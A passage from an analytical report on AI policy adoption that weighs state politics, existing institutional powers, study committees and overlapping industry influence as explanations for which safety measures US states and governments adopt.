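The study counts bills introduced on all AI subjects, from deepfakes to healthcare. Legislators can introduce bills that have no chance of passing, so a high count may include many failed bills. The count also depends heavily on the definition of an AI bill, since Pham and colleagues found 1,564 state bills in a shorter period. The study describes Virginia as having a Republican governor in one result and a Democratic one in another, so its placement of individual states needs some caution.

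Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion about parties by studying adopted laws. In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, they found that Democratic control made a state more likely to adopt AI policies between 2018 and 2022, while unemployment and inflation made it less likely. Across 32 recorded votes, they also found that voting on AI became more partisan over time. Illinois doesn't fit that trend, because no House member voted against SB 315. Frontier safety may divide the parties less than other AI issues do, or the companies' support may have reassured Republicans.

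State politics can't fully explain which safety measures a state adopts. California's legislature kept safety frameworks in SB 53 but removed audits from the same bill. The income, age and party loyalties of the state's residents did not change between the two decisions, so they can't explain the different outcomes.

### Tools that institutions already have

Governments and labs may first adopt the measures their existing powers and staff allow. If so, a contested measure can be adopted quickly if an official already has the authority to impose it, and a clear, uncontested measure may be delayed if nobody can run it. Matland's model covers part of this explanation, since it holds that resources decide the outcome when ambiguity and conflict are both low.

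An informal analysis on an online forum looked for this pattern by scoring 21 governance documents, including the EU AI Act and several labs' frameworks, on their coverage of 29 types of risk. A document scored 0 if it ignored a risk, 1 if it mentioned it, 2 if it included specific provisions, and 3 if it also provided for enforcement. The average score was 0.64. Risks of losing control of AI averaged the highest, at 1.04, and economic risks the lowest, at 0.30. The author suggests this is because labs already test models and publish documents about them, while dealing with job losses would require labour ministries, schools and welfare systems to act together.

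The scores are weak evidence for this explanation, though it is reasonable. The author chose the documents partly for their relevance to frontier AI, which would favour frontier risks whatever tools existed. The author also reports that no company document scored 3 on any risk, but gives Anthropic's policy an average of 2.3 in two categories, which is impossible without at least one 3. The scores measure which risks a document covers, not how quickly anyone adopted it.

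Existing legal powers may explain why officials impose some measures faster than others. In June 2026, the US government used existing export control powers to restrict Anthropic's models. Italy's privacy regulator used existing data protection law to restrict ChatGPT about four months after its launch, whereas the EU took years to write and pass the AI Act. Both restrictions were contested, but neither required a new statute.

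Many states have set up committees to study AI before legislating. *Regulating AI* (2026) counts 31 such states, of which 18 had published reports, and cites earlier research that states with these committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. The committees may supply expertise that legislators lack. But states that already want to regulate AI are also more likely to set up a committee, so the committees may not be the cause of the laws.

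Illinois required audits before there was a recognised standard for them, which shows that a measure can become law before the tools for it exist. The audits do not start until 2028, which suggests that missing tools may delay carrying out a measure more than enacting it.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

Six cases are too few to distinguish among eight explanations: ambiguity, conflict, cost, the spread of benefits, incidents, copying, state politics and available tools. Even if each factor could only be high or low, there would be 256 combinations, and six cases can cover at most six of them. Denford and colleagues had 50 states to compare and five factors, which give 32 combinations.

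The same organisations also appear in most of the cases. Anthropic published the first safety framework, proposed a transparency law to legislators, revealed Mythos, supported the Illinois bill and disclosed the incidents that led to the federal reporting demand. Its influence could therefore be evidence that measures spread because they fit industry practice, because organisations share people, or because incidents prompt action. Treating these cases as independent would count one company's choices several times.

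Each adoption also changes the conditions for the next. California's law requiring safety frameworks made a similar law in Illinois less costly to comply with, less ambiguous and less contested. A lab that complied in California could use much the same document in Illinois, and had less reason to fight a duty it already had. Legislators in Illinois could see from California's text what such a law could look like, and could copy it.

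Comparing clauses within one bill avoids part of this problem. California removed audits from SB 53 but kept frameworks, and the legislators, political conditions and preceding incidents were the same for both. The remaining possible reasons are ambiguity, conflict, cost, fit with existing practice and the shortage of auditors. Each would have favored frameworks over audits, so this case cannot show which of them mattered.
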